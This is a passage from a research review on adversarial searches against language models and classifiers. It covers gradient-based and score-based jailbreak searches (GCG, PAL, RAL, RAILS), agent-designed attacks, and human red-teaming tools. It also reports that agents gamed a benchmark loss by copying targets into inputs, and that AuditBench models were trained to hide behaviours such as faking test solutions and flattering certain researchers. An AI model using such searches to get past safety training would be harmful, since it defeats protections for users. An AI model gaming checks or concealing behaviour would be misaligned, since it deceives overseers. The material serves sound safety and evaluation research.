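All this assumes that a word or patch with a high attention weight has a large effect on the answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption on classifiers and question-answering models, mainly BiLSTMs. These are an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, then combines the results for all its words using a single set of attention weights.

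"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention shows how important each word is, it should agree with other measures of importance. The paper compares attention with the size of the gradient for each word and with the change in the output when the word is deleted. The second measure gives the ranking that attention is supposed to replace in a search. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on only half.

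For film reviews, the correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word was about 0.3, so the two rankings put about 65% of word pairs in the same order. The correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37. In a task of telling hockey messages from baseball messages, both correlations were only about 0.1. The gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

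Jain and Wallace suggest that the problem arises because the numbers for each position already reflect the surrounding words by the time the network computes the attention weights. A high weight at "performance" may therefore be due to "Perfect". In support of this, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 for film reviews in a much simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. Transformers also mix information from surrounding words into each position.

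Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention explains an answer, different attention weights should lead to a different answer. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was", and the output stayed the same. They could do this for many texts, and even shuffling the weights at random often hardly changed the output.

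Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second argument. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong.

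Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights contain useful information about words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and gave it fixed weights for combining the words. The table shows the classifier's F1 score with four kinds of weights. F1 is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
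|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from a trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a BiLSTM trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's ordinary attention weights worked best on all three tasks, even though the simple classifier could have learned its own weights. The alternative weights came from a network that gave nearly the same answers as the original, but they were much less useful to another model. Attention weights can therefore carry information about words that is not specific to one network. Maheshwary and colleagues needed this to be true when they used attention weights from a stand-in model, though they also needed the weights to transfer from one collection of texts to another.

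In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to have more effect on the answer, but they were a noisy predictor, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. A searcher who has gradients can therefore usually get a better ranking from them, though this requires a backward pass.

Most of this evidence comes from networks with one set of attention weights, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. In a transformer with 144 sets, the searcher also has to choose which ones to use and how to combine them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), an average over many sets was uninformative. The study compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where most failures occurred, the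 share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Averaging may have hidden differences between failures and successes in individual sets.

Mei and colleagues found better agreement in their vision encoder. When they showed the language model only half of the image patches, it did better with the half that had the most attention than with a random half.

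### What a search needs from a ranking

A search can tolerate much less accurate attention weights than an explanation can. If attention points to the wrong word, an explanation based on it is false. A score-based search that starts with the wrong word only wastes some queries, because it tests every replacement on the target before keeping it.

Suppose a review has 200 words with ten synonyms each, and only one word can be replaced to change the label. The search tests all ten synonyms of a word before moving on to the next. In a random order, it reaches the right word after about 100 others on average and uses about 1,005 queries. Ranking the words by deletion takes 200 queries, so the total is 210 even if the right word is ranked first. Ranking them by attention weight takes no queries, so the search uses fewer than 210 whenever the right word is in the top 20.

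If the text has five words instead of 200, deletion and the ten tests together take 15 queries, and an attention ranking uses fewer only if it puts the right word first. A noisy ranking is therefore most likely to be worth using on long texts, where deletion takes the most queries. The ranking must also require no extra queries, as when the target returns its attention weights with each answer or a stand-in model supplies them.

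Correlation over all the words may also be the wrong measure for choosing which words to change. A search usually changes only a few, so the order of the unimportant ones doesn't matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant words may have lowered their correlations, and that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. They doubted that noise from unimportant words fully explained the low correlations, because it should have lowered the correlation between gradients and deletion by as much.

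### Taking replacement words from intermediate layers

Hidden activations can also suggest replacements for a word. A tuned lens turns an earlier layer's activations into next-token probabilities by passing them through a small linear map, then through the output step the model normally applies to its last layer. Training adjusts the map to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The earlier layers' predictions are often plausible but different from the final answer, so they might make good replacements.

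Dhole (2025) tried this in *Adversarial Lens*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the source of replacement words and the target. The model rated the quality of arguments, and the test measured how often it preferred the better of two. Dhole replaced one token in each argument with a token predicted at an intermediate layer. The method uses the activations that layers pass on, not attention weights, although the paper's title refers to attention layers. It needs no input gradients, but it does use the part of the model that turns activations into token probabilities.

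Accuracy fell from 42% to 34% when the model worked from a few examples in the prompt, and from 60% to 57% for a version fine-tuned on the task. The test set had only 75 examples, so these drops amount to about six and two more errors and could be due to chance. Results also varied with the layer and position of the replaced token. In about a quarter of the 36 combinations Dhole tried, accuracy was higher than on the original arguments.

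Some replacements also made the text ungrammatical. Dhole's second method avoids this by having the model rewrite everything after the new token, but this may change the argument's meaning. Even one new word can make an argument better or worse, in which case a different rating might be correct.

The method also never checks whether a replacement has the intended effect. The BEAST and ADAPT searches described earlier also take candidates from a language model's predictions, but they test each one and keep the best. Predictions from intermediate layers could give such a search more candidates. Dhole's experiment doesn't show whether these candidates would be better than the final layer's predictions or ordinary synonyms.

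### Predicting the gradient from hidden activations

A more ambitious use of hidden activations is to estimate the gradient itself. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, do this with a linear map:

$$\nabla_x S(x) \approx A\,h(x) + b$$

where *S* is the score that the searcher wants to raise, *h*(*x*) is the list of hidden activations at some layer, and *A* and *b* are fixed numbers that they fit in advance.

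The two-number text example shows how this can work. Its loss was *e*₁² + *e*₂, with gradient (2*e*₁, 1). Suppose the model has a hidden activation *h* equal to *e*₁. At the starting token, *h* is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1). At token A, *h* is −1 and the gradient is (−2, 1). A straight line through these two cases gives (2*h*, 1), which is the exact gradient everywhere. If the loss were *e*₁⁴ + *e*₂, the first entry of the gradient would be 4*e*₁³, and no straight line could match it everywhere.

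Ciosek and colleagues proved that a linear map is the best possible predictor for an idealised kind of very wide network. Real transformers don't meet the proof's conditions, so whether a linear map works for them has to be tested by experiment.

To fit the map, they ran forward and backward passes on a set of example prompts and recorded the activations and true gradients. They repeated this at several steps of a gradient search so that the data would also include altered inputs. Once the map is fitted, the search needs no backward pass, and the forward pass can stop at the layer whose activations the map uses. If a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the forward pass stops a quarter of the way through the model, each prediction takes a twelfth of the arithmetic of an exact gradient.

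To test this, they took prompts that three safety-trained models had refused and made small changes to the embeddings rather than to the text. The table shows how often the models then complied.

| Model | One step, exact | One step, predicted | Ten steps, exact | Ten steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
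| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, the one-step search ran about twelve times as fast with predicted gradients as with exact ones, handling 60.5 prompts per second instead of 5.1. Predicted gradients led to success on only about half as many prompts, but the search still found more than six times as many adversarial inputs per second. This suits someone who needs many adversarial inputs for training and doesn't mind which prompts they come from, but not a tester who wants to know whether a particular input can be made to fail.

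Taking more steps greatly improved the search with exact gradients but did little for the one with predicted gradients. Ciosek and colleagues think errors in the predicted gradients build up over the steps. An exact gradient corrects the search when the input has moved too far in some direction, while the fixed map may repeat the same mistake at each step.

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, between 59% and 65% of the predicted signs were correct, and the cosine between the predicted and true gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43. The predicted gradient is poor, but computing it takes only part of one forward pass. NES would need nearly 2,000 queries to reach a cosine of 0.4 on the 5,376 embedding numbers of the five-word review in BERT.

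Better agreement with the exact gradient didn't always mean more successes. On Qwen2.5-3B, a single step of limited Euclidean length succeeded on 12.6% of prompts with a predicted gradient and 6.1% with the exact one. Predictions from a map fitted on a different set of prompts had a lower cosine similarity with the exact gradient but succeeded on 20.7%. One possible reason is that Ciosek and colleagues scaled the gradients used for fitting to the same length for every token. The predicted step therefore spreads its changes over the whole prompt, while an exact step may concentrate most of its change on a few tokens.

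The method was also less reliable on a second collection of prompts. A single predicted sign step succeeded on none of 50 prompts for either Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, while a single exact sign step succeeded on 6% for each model.

Fitting the map requires true gradients from the target, so the method mainly saves computation and does little for someone without white-box access. A searcher who could see activations and scores might estimate the training gradients from queries, but would have to make many of the queries that the method is meant to avoid. A map works only for the model, layer and kind of target output it was fitted to, and may need refitting for other prompts. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after about 1,300 to 2,100 inputs.

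Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients in GCG, where errors matter less because the gradient only supplies the shortlist. On the main set of 320 prompts, the success rates with exact and predicted gradients were 5.0% and 4.4% for Qwen3-4B, 49.4% and 50.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, and 17.2% and 19.4% for Llama-2-7B. These differences are well within the margin of error.

The searches with predicted gradients ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This is surprising because the backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic in standard GCG. The speed-up may come from fewer candidates per step or differences in the software.

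It's also unclear how much the predicted gradient contributed to these results. Ciosek and colleagues compared the search with random text chosen without a search, which did much worse on two of the three models. They did not test a search that draws its shortlist at random and then chooses among the candidates with the same forward passes, so the successes could be due largely to the exact losses computed in those passes.

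## How much gradients add once scores are visible

Replacing the gradient in GCG with random numbers would show how much the gradient contributes to a search that also tests its candidates with forward passes. Comparing two other searches, PAL and RAL, comes close to this experiment. PAL is a variant of GCG that uses the gradient to list promising replacement tokens. RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its list is random. Both then run a forward pass on each candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

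Ben-Tov and Sharif included both in a benchmark of 14 text searches. Each search used GCG's loss to look for 20 tokens that, added to a request, would make a safety-trained model start its answer with a fixed string. Each method was tested on four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B) and 15 requests, with three random starting texts for each combination, making 180 tasks. A run could use up to 3 × 10^17 operations, about as many as 500 steps of GCG.

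For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged each method's ranks. The table shows the two leading methods, GCG and RAL.

| Search | How it lists candidates | Candidates tested per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged with those of earlier steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
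| RAL | At random | 32 | about 5 |

Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least 1.48 apart, a threshold that corrects for comparing all 91 pairs of methods. PAL ranked significantly better than both GCG and RAL, which tests random candidates. GCG and RAL did not differ significantly from each other. HotFlip, which follows the gradient without testing any candidates, did significantly worse than every other method, and far worse than RAL.

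RAL requires the log-probability of every token in the target string, which is more than most commercial chatbots return, although Ben-Tov and Sharif call it a black-box search.

### What the gap between PAL and RAL measures

Most comparisons between gradient-based and score-based searches change several things at once. But PAL and RAL share the same basic procedure, starting texts and targets, so their gap of about two ranks is the benchmark's cleanest estimate of what the gradient adds.

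Comparing PAL with RAL still doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because PAL tried 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32. With the same budget, RAL could take about four times as many steps, but it had fewer candidates to choose from at each step. Running each search with both 32 and 128 candidates would separate the effect of candidate count from that of the gradient. Computing the gradient is only about 2% of a PAL step, so it hardly affects the comparison.

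PAL and GCG use the same gradient but were about 1.5 ranks apart. They differ mainly in how they sample candidates, so such details mattered nearly as much as having the gradient.

This fits Ciosek and colleagues' finding that GCG works almost as well with poorly predicted gradients. As they point out, the gradient only has to get enough useful tokens onto the shortlist. A random shortlist can do the same if useful tokens are common.

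### What the ranks leave out

Ranks have an advantage over average losses because some tasks are much harder than others, and a few difficult tasks could dominate an average. On Gemma 3, GCG's final loss averaged 0.60 across the 45 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.38. But ranks don't show how large the gap in loss is, so a method two places behind another may have reached almost the same loss or a far higher one.

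A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are compared. Ben-Tov and Sharif later added McPAL, which combines PAL's settings with MAC's averaged gradients. PAL's mean rank then worsened from about 3 to 3.49, although PAL had not changed. McPAL came first with 3.26, but its mean rank was too close to those of PAL and MAC to count as better.

The methods ranked in nearly the same order by how well their texts made the models comply as they did by loss, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in absolute value. But the 14 methods varied widely in quality, so the correlation could be this high whether or not PAL's lead over RAL made a practical difference.

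The order also held up at smaller budgets, at least down to a tenth of the full one:

| Budget in operations | Approximate steps of GCG | Rank correlation with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 167 | 0.98 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 50 | 0.91 |
| 10^16 | 17 | 0.58 |

PAL came first and HotFlip last at all three budgets. Beam searches compared better with the other methods at small budgets than at the full one, because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. Even at small budgets they trailed PAL, MAC and RAL, so RAL doesn't need an especially long run to do well.

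Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the benchmark on four embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. Search engines use such lists to match passages with queries. The task was to add 30 tokens to a passage so that its list would be close to those of queries on a particular topic. PAL had the best mean rank at 2.31, followed by MAC at 2.48 and GCG at 3.14. Mean ranks had to differ by 2.03 to be significantly different, so these three methods, all of which use gradients, were tied. The full ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on language models, which suggests that the order does not depend on safety training or on producing a fixed string.

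One experiment tested whether attention weights help a search that already has gradients. It added a term to MAC's usual loss that favors added text that the model pays more attention to. On 100 requests that the search had not used, the resulting texts had slightly lower median success than those found with the ordinary loss. But when a single text had to work for ten requests at once, the attention term raised the median by about half. The experiment covered one model, with only seven runs in the second setting, so it doesn't show a consistent gain, but it doesn't show that the term has no effect either.

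### A harder target and AI-designed searches

*Claudini* (2026) reports a comparison of 33 published methods in which searches without gradients did much worse. Each search had 15 input tokens and a budget of 10^17 operations to make the model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. This target is harmless and has no natural opening or familiar phrase that a search could exploit.

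The table gives the final loss on targets not used to develop or tune the searches. GCG appears twice, once with Li and colleagues' adjusted gradient.

| Search | Uses gradients | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, adjusted gradient | Yes | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| MAC | Yes | 3.42 | 3.85 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| LLS, a genetic search | No | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Yes | 12.15 | 11.01 |
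| PEZ | Yes | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| PRS, a random search | No | 9.82 | 12.33 |
| RAILS, a random search | No | 11.11 | 13.01 |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce an average loss of about 11.8 across the five models, so the searches without gradients had made little progress. GCG did far better, but its loss of 4.43 still corresponds to a typical probability of only 1.2% per token. PEZ and GBDA also used gradients but did no better than the genetic search, so having gradients is not enough to beat a search without them. RAL was not among the 33 methods.

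*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could design better searches. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and results of the published methods, wrote a new search, tested it, studied the outcome and started again. After about 100 rounds, its best searches had an average loss of 1.85. The best published method reached 3.23 with its default settings, and automatic tuning of the published methods lowered the best result to 2.51.

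The best-performing designs mostly combined existing ideas. One combined the adjusted gradient with ADC, a continuous relaxation. ADC keeps a weighted mixture of tokens at every position and narrows each mixture towards a single token as more of the target output becomes correct. An agent running a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination.

These searches all need gradients, which they use to change the whole text at once rather than to shortlist candidates. The gap between PAL and RAL may therefore understate how much gradients can help a better algorithm. But the improvement was uneven. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's version 82, one of the two with the best average, had a loss of 4.49, which was worse than ordinary GCG and much worse than the 3.05 that GCG reached after tuning.

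The new searches also worked on a task the agent had not designed them for. The task was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in documents, print one harmless word. The best search succeeded on all 50 test documents, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned published methods.

### Why the comparisons disagree

RAILS, the random search at the bottom of the table, looks far better in the paper that introduced it, *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026). That paper compared the basic version of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B, using 250,000 candidate evaluations and 20 added tokens for each. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, with uncertainties of four and five percentage points. GCG could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than RAILS, but the difference is much smaller than in *Claudini*.

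A larger compute budget can't explain this, because on Llama-2-7B the limit in *Claudini* allows very roughly 200,000 to 300,000 forward passes, about the same as in the other test. The measures differ, though. Nurlanov and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of comparing losses, and a text can elicit a harmful answer without reaching an especially low loss.

The kind of target probably matters more. Chatbots often use cooperative openings such as "Sure", so many changes to the input may make one more likely. Ten random tokens are a very unlikely output, so there may be only a few changes that help.

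Suppose one replacement in 20 lowers the loss. A random list of 128 candidates then has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one useful token, and a gradient can only improve the choice among them. If one replacement in 5,000 helps, that chance falls to 2.5%, and a gradient that makes useful tokens ten times as common on the list raises it to 23%. This suggests that gradients add little when useful replacements are plentiful and a great deal when they are rare. These papers don't include a direct test of this, which would require running PAL and RAL on both kinds of target.

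Whatever the target, searching without gradients makes it easier to use several models that split text differently. A gradient ranks the tokens of one model's vocabulary, so gradients from such models are hard to combine. RAILS only compares losses, so Nurlanov and colleagues could run it on several such models at once to look for text that would transfer to other models.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

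In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why attacks on image classifiers were easier to evaluate. Researchers could agree on a limit to how much each pixel could change, and anyone could check whether the label was wrong. With a chatbot, almost any input is allowed, and success often depends on whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually have another language model judge this, and it makes mistakes too. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later test may be of a different system.

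*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues for attacks that need only the target model's answers. It trains a language model to write adversarial inputs, using a judge's scores of the target's answers. Training requires gradients of the attacking model but not of the target. The table compares the paper's test conditions with those of the other papers.

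| Comparison | Computation | Added or starting text | Goal of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Equal limit on operations | 20 tokens, random start where the method needs one | Same fixed string |
| *Claudini* | Equal limit on operations | 15 tokens, shortcuts excluded | Same random tokens |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, matched test | Equal number of evaluations | 20 tokens | Fixed opening |
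| Nurlanov and colleagues, main results | Not equal | Differs | Differs |
| *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* | Only the number of answers is equal | Differs | Differs |

The main results for RAILS show how much these conditions matter. On Llama-2-7B, the reported success rate is 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, but the GCG figure comes from other papers. RAILS could evaluate up to about 614,000 candidates. A classifier then checked 100 of them, and up to 20 of those that passed were tried on the target.

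In the matched test, adding this selection step and a modified loss raised RAILS from 42% to 78%, even with a single try. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that choosing candidates by their actual effect matters more than having gradients. But they did not give GCG the same selection step, which might have improved its results as much.

The fifth comparison in the table allows every main method 512 answers from the target per request, which is a sensible limit if the target's owner monitors or charges for queries. The comparison provides little evidence about the value of gradients, because one method trains an attacking model while another runs a long search on local hardware. Human raters in the same comparison also found that automatic judges could overstate success rates by as much as 213%.

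The choice of starting text can distort even a test with a fixed string. In *Claudini*, agents looked for ways to lower the loss. One running GPT-5.5 copied the ten target tokens into the starting text of the 15-token input, and its loss on new targets fell to 0.04. In a separate experiment, the Claude agent started each search from the best result of the previous one, which cut the reported loss from about 1.2 to 0.03 without improving the algorithm. *Claudini* excludes such versions from its main comparisons.

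The wording around the added tokens can matter more than the search for them. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a handwritten template with no search had a 72% success rate on Gemma 3, compared with 2% without the template. Searching for additional tokens for one request at a time added at most about six points. People and language models searching in plain language can also succeed where token search fails. Rando and colleagues note this for human testers, and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports it for generated prompts.

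Default settings can also make comparisons unfair. In *Claudini*, automatic tuning on one model lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to that of the best untuned method. An author who tunes a new search but runs GCG with its defaults could easily mistake the benefit of tuning for that of the new idea. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune the methods separately for each model, so their ranking might change with such tuning.

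### Why gradients help more with images

An image search can use every entry of the gradient in the same step. For Inception v3, that means changing 268,203 input values at once, each in a direction that helps. A search without gradients needs hundreds or thousands of queries to make up for this.

Random testing is a poor substitute for the gradient because there are so many possible steps. In the earlier linear model, with equally large weights, following the gradient's signs has about 518 times the effect of a typical random choice of signs. The best of 512 random choices would have only about three times the typical effect, or 0.6% of the gradient's effect.

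Each step of GCG replaces a single token. The best of 512 random replacements is, on average, in the top 0.2% of all possible replacements. With only the 32 candidates that RAL tests, the best is still in the top 3% on average. The harm from missing the very best replacements depends on the target, which may be why the random-token test is so hard for these searches.

The gradient is also less accurate for text, because a search can't change a token in small steps. So even with a gradient, the search has to test its candidates with forward passes, which account for nearly all of its computation. A search with exact scores but no gradient can run the same tests.

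Relaxations such as ADC are closer to a search over images, since they use the gradient to adjust every position at once. They lose some of this benefit when they convert the mixtures of tokens back into real tokens. PEZ and GBDA lost most of it, while the agent-designed searches kept enough to beat GCG on four of the five models.

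## What partial access does for human testers and auditors

An automated search needs a program that can detect when an input has worked. A program can check for a fixed string or a wrong image label, but it can't reliably detect whether a story describes an injury. People do the searching for tasks like that, and they need the model's internal numbers in a form they can use.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much such numbers helped. Their target was a classifier with 304 million parameters, which is small by today's standards.

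### The Redwood experiment

The classifier took three sentences of fan fiction followed by one new sentence, and estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier to filter a story-writing model, rejecting every sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This limit also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. About 3 in 100,000 of the sentences that passed still contained an injury, so someone reading them at random would need to read about 33,000 on average to find one.

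Contractors looked for failures on purpose. They had to produce a passage that clearly described an injury but scored below the limit. Their editing tool started them off with an injurious passage, rescored it as they changed it, and gave them two aids:

- It highlighted the most influential tokens in yellow. A token's influence was the size of the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to that token's embedding.
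- Clicking on a token opened a list of replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the score. A separate language model had suggested them as plausible words for that place in the sentence.

This is hill climbing in which a person chooses the changes. The tool finds words that lower the score, and the contractor rejects any that remove the injury. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the passages by itself, but its output had little variety, and many of the passages were harmless but wrongly flagged by a classifier.

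The table shows the average number of minutes a contractor took to find one adversarial passage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second classifier had trained on adversarial passages from earlier rounds of the project.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Adversarially trained | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast on the original classifier and 1.7 times as fast on the adversarially trained one. If the four averages are independent, the intervals imply a speed-up of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times on the original classifier and 1.1 to 2.5 times on the trained one. The tool almost certainly helped, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether it helped more on the trained classifier. Adversarial training had a slightly larger effect than the tool, roughly doubling the time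 contractors needed, with or without the tool.

### Which aid did the work?

Nobody knows, because contractors always had both aids or neither. In a follow-up post, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, confirms that the team did not analyse them separately. (The username belongs to Daniel Ziegler.)

The question matters because sorting replacements requires access only to scores, while highlighting uses gradients. The size of a gradient shows that a token matters but not which replacement would lower the score, which the sorted list shows directly. A tool with only scores could also choose which tokens to highlight by deleting each one in turn, which would take at most 257 forward passes per passage. A tester with only score access could therefore probably have got most of the benefit.

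The contractors without the tool probably saw scores too. In the project's first round, they had used a plain web page that displayed the classifier's score for whatever they typed, and they could submit a passage only once the score was low enough. If the timed comparison used a similar page, it measured only what sorted replacements and highlighting add for someone who can already see the score after every edit, and the 7 and 18 minutes saved don't include the benefit of seeing the score itself.

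The starting text may also have saved time. Contractors wrote their own passages on the plain page, whereas the tool gave them one to edit. If the same was true in the timed comparison, part of the saving came from not having to write a passage from scratch.

Most of the failures that contractors found were weak. In a typical one, the new sentence only hints that a character cut someone's throat the day before. dmz attributes this to the instructions, which told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they stayed close to the border. Nate Thomas, a colleague, later used the tool to write a passage in which a character dies violently and explicitly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Writing the passage took about 40 minutes and several rounds of swapping words for the best replacement on the list. dmz guesses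 that the tool saves much more time on blatant failures, but the team did not time anyone finding them without it.

### Highlighting for question writers

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) was an earlier trial of gradient-based highlighting. The researchers asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions that people could answer but a model could not. As each writer typed, the interface showed the model's top five guesses, where in the question it first got the answer right, and the words that had contributed most to its prediction.

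For a neural network, the interface computed the importance of word *i* from its embedding *v*ᵢ and the gradient of the model's prediction *f*:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

This is the straight-line estimate from the section on text, used here to approximate how far the prediction would fall if the word were removed by replacing its embedding with zeros. Unlike the size of the gradient, it also shows whether the word counts for or against the answer.

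The 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, which were hard for models. In the first round, a network that no author had targeted answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly and 32.4% of the new ones. Experienced players answered 84.2% of ordinary questions correctly and 89.7% of the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, no group of authors worked without the highlighting, so these results don't show that it helped. The evidence that it did comes from edit histories and interviews. In one history, an author deleted the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and added a clue that led the model to the wrong answer. But that model was a search engine, and its highlighting came from matching words, not from gradients. In the one detailed history for the neural network, the author edited the highlighted words repeatedly but gave up because the model kept getting the answer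 right. In interviews, several authors said that finding out which clues were overused helped them most. They learned this from what the model recognised and from the old questions that the interface displayed. Both are information about the training data, not about the network's internals.

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reports better evidence that highlighting helps, though on a different task. Participants had to predict how an image classifier would respond to photographs that tend to fool such models. Highlighting the influential parts of the image improved their predictions about four times as much as showing them example images. Both aids together worked slightly worse than highlighting alone, which is a reason not to assume that both of Redwood's aids helped. Testers who can predict a mistake should be better able to cause one, but the study did not test this.

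### Suggestions chosen by the target's answers or its scores

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-controlled comparison. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, chose a phrase in it as the answer, and tried to write a question that a question-answering model would get wrong, earning a bonus for each success. Most had an assistant, a second model that suggested questions they could accept, edit or ignore.

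The assistant could order its suggestions in three ways, each requiring a different level of access to the target. Ranking them by how likely the assistant found them requires no access. Putting first the questions the target answers wrongly requires only its answers. Putting first the questions it is least confident about requires its confidence scores. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to the conditions and had other people check the questions. The table shows the minutes workers took per confirmed success. Workers without an assistant took 81 minutes.

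| Questions used to train the assistant | Assistant's own order | Target's wrong answers first | Target's least confident first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58 | 29 | 55 |
| Adversarial | 41 | 21 | 30 |
| Both | 45 | 32 | 28 |
| Adversarial, with answers also suggested | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Both, with answers also suggested | 37 | 13 | 31 |

Using the target's answers always beat having no access, and it beat using scores in four of the five rows. A wrong answer shows that the target has failed, while low confidence only suggests that it might. Most of the time saved came from a higher success rate rather than faster writing. When the assistant had trained on adversarial questions and put questions the target got wrong first, each question took about as long as without an assistant (64 seconds against 62), but the share that fooled the target rose from 1.9% to 6.3%. Suggesting answers as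 well cut the typical time per question to between 39 and 58 seconds. Each condition had 2,000 questions, so the slowest conditions had only about 40 successes, and small differences in the table may be noise.

Scores were of little use here because a program could check the target's answer against the phrase the worker had chosen. The program found likely failures first, and people only had to confirm or improve them. At Redwood, only a person could recognise a failure, so the score was the best signal a program could provide.

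### AI testers with access to a model's internals

Much of the recent work replaces the human tester with an AI agent. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that automation covers more ground but lacks the contextual judgement to recognise real-world harms, and that fewer researchers have studied tools that assist people. Agents do have one advantage for measuring the value of access, because researchers can rerun an agent with each set of tools, while a human who has learned the answer can't take the test again.

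In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 language models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. One behaviour was to give researchers from one particular company only positive feedback. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The task is broader than finding one adversarial input, because the agent has to describe a pattern of behaviour.

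With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used no internal information. Each had an auxiliary model write many varied prompts and collected the target's replies. One let the target continue raw text without the usual chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third forced it to begin its reply with given words (51.6%). These tools still require more control over the target's input than a chat window provides.

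The white-box tools read or altered the target's hidden activations. Their average effect on the agent's success rate depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, and made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. With one tool, which shifted the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models' outputs often described faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

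The agent sometimes failed to use the information its tools provided. One target faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked up activations related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general coding questions. The same tool helped a great deal in another case, where the agent identified a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. With either of two tools that only collect replies, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs.

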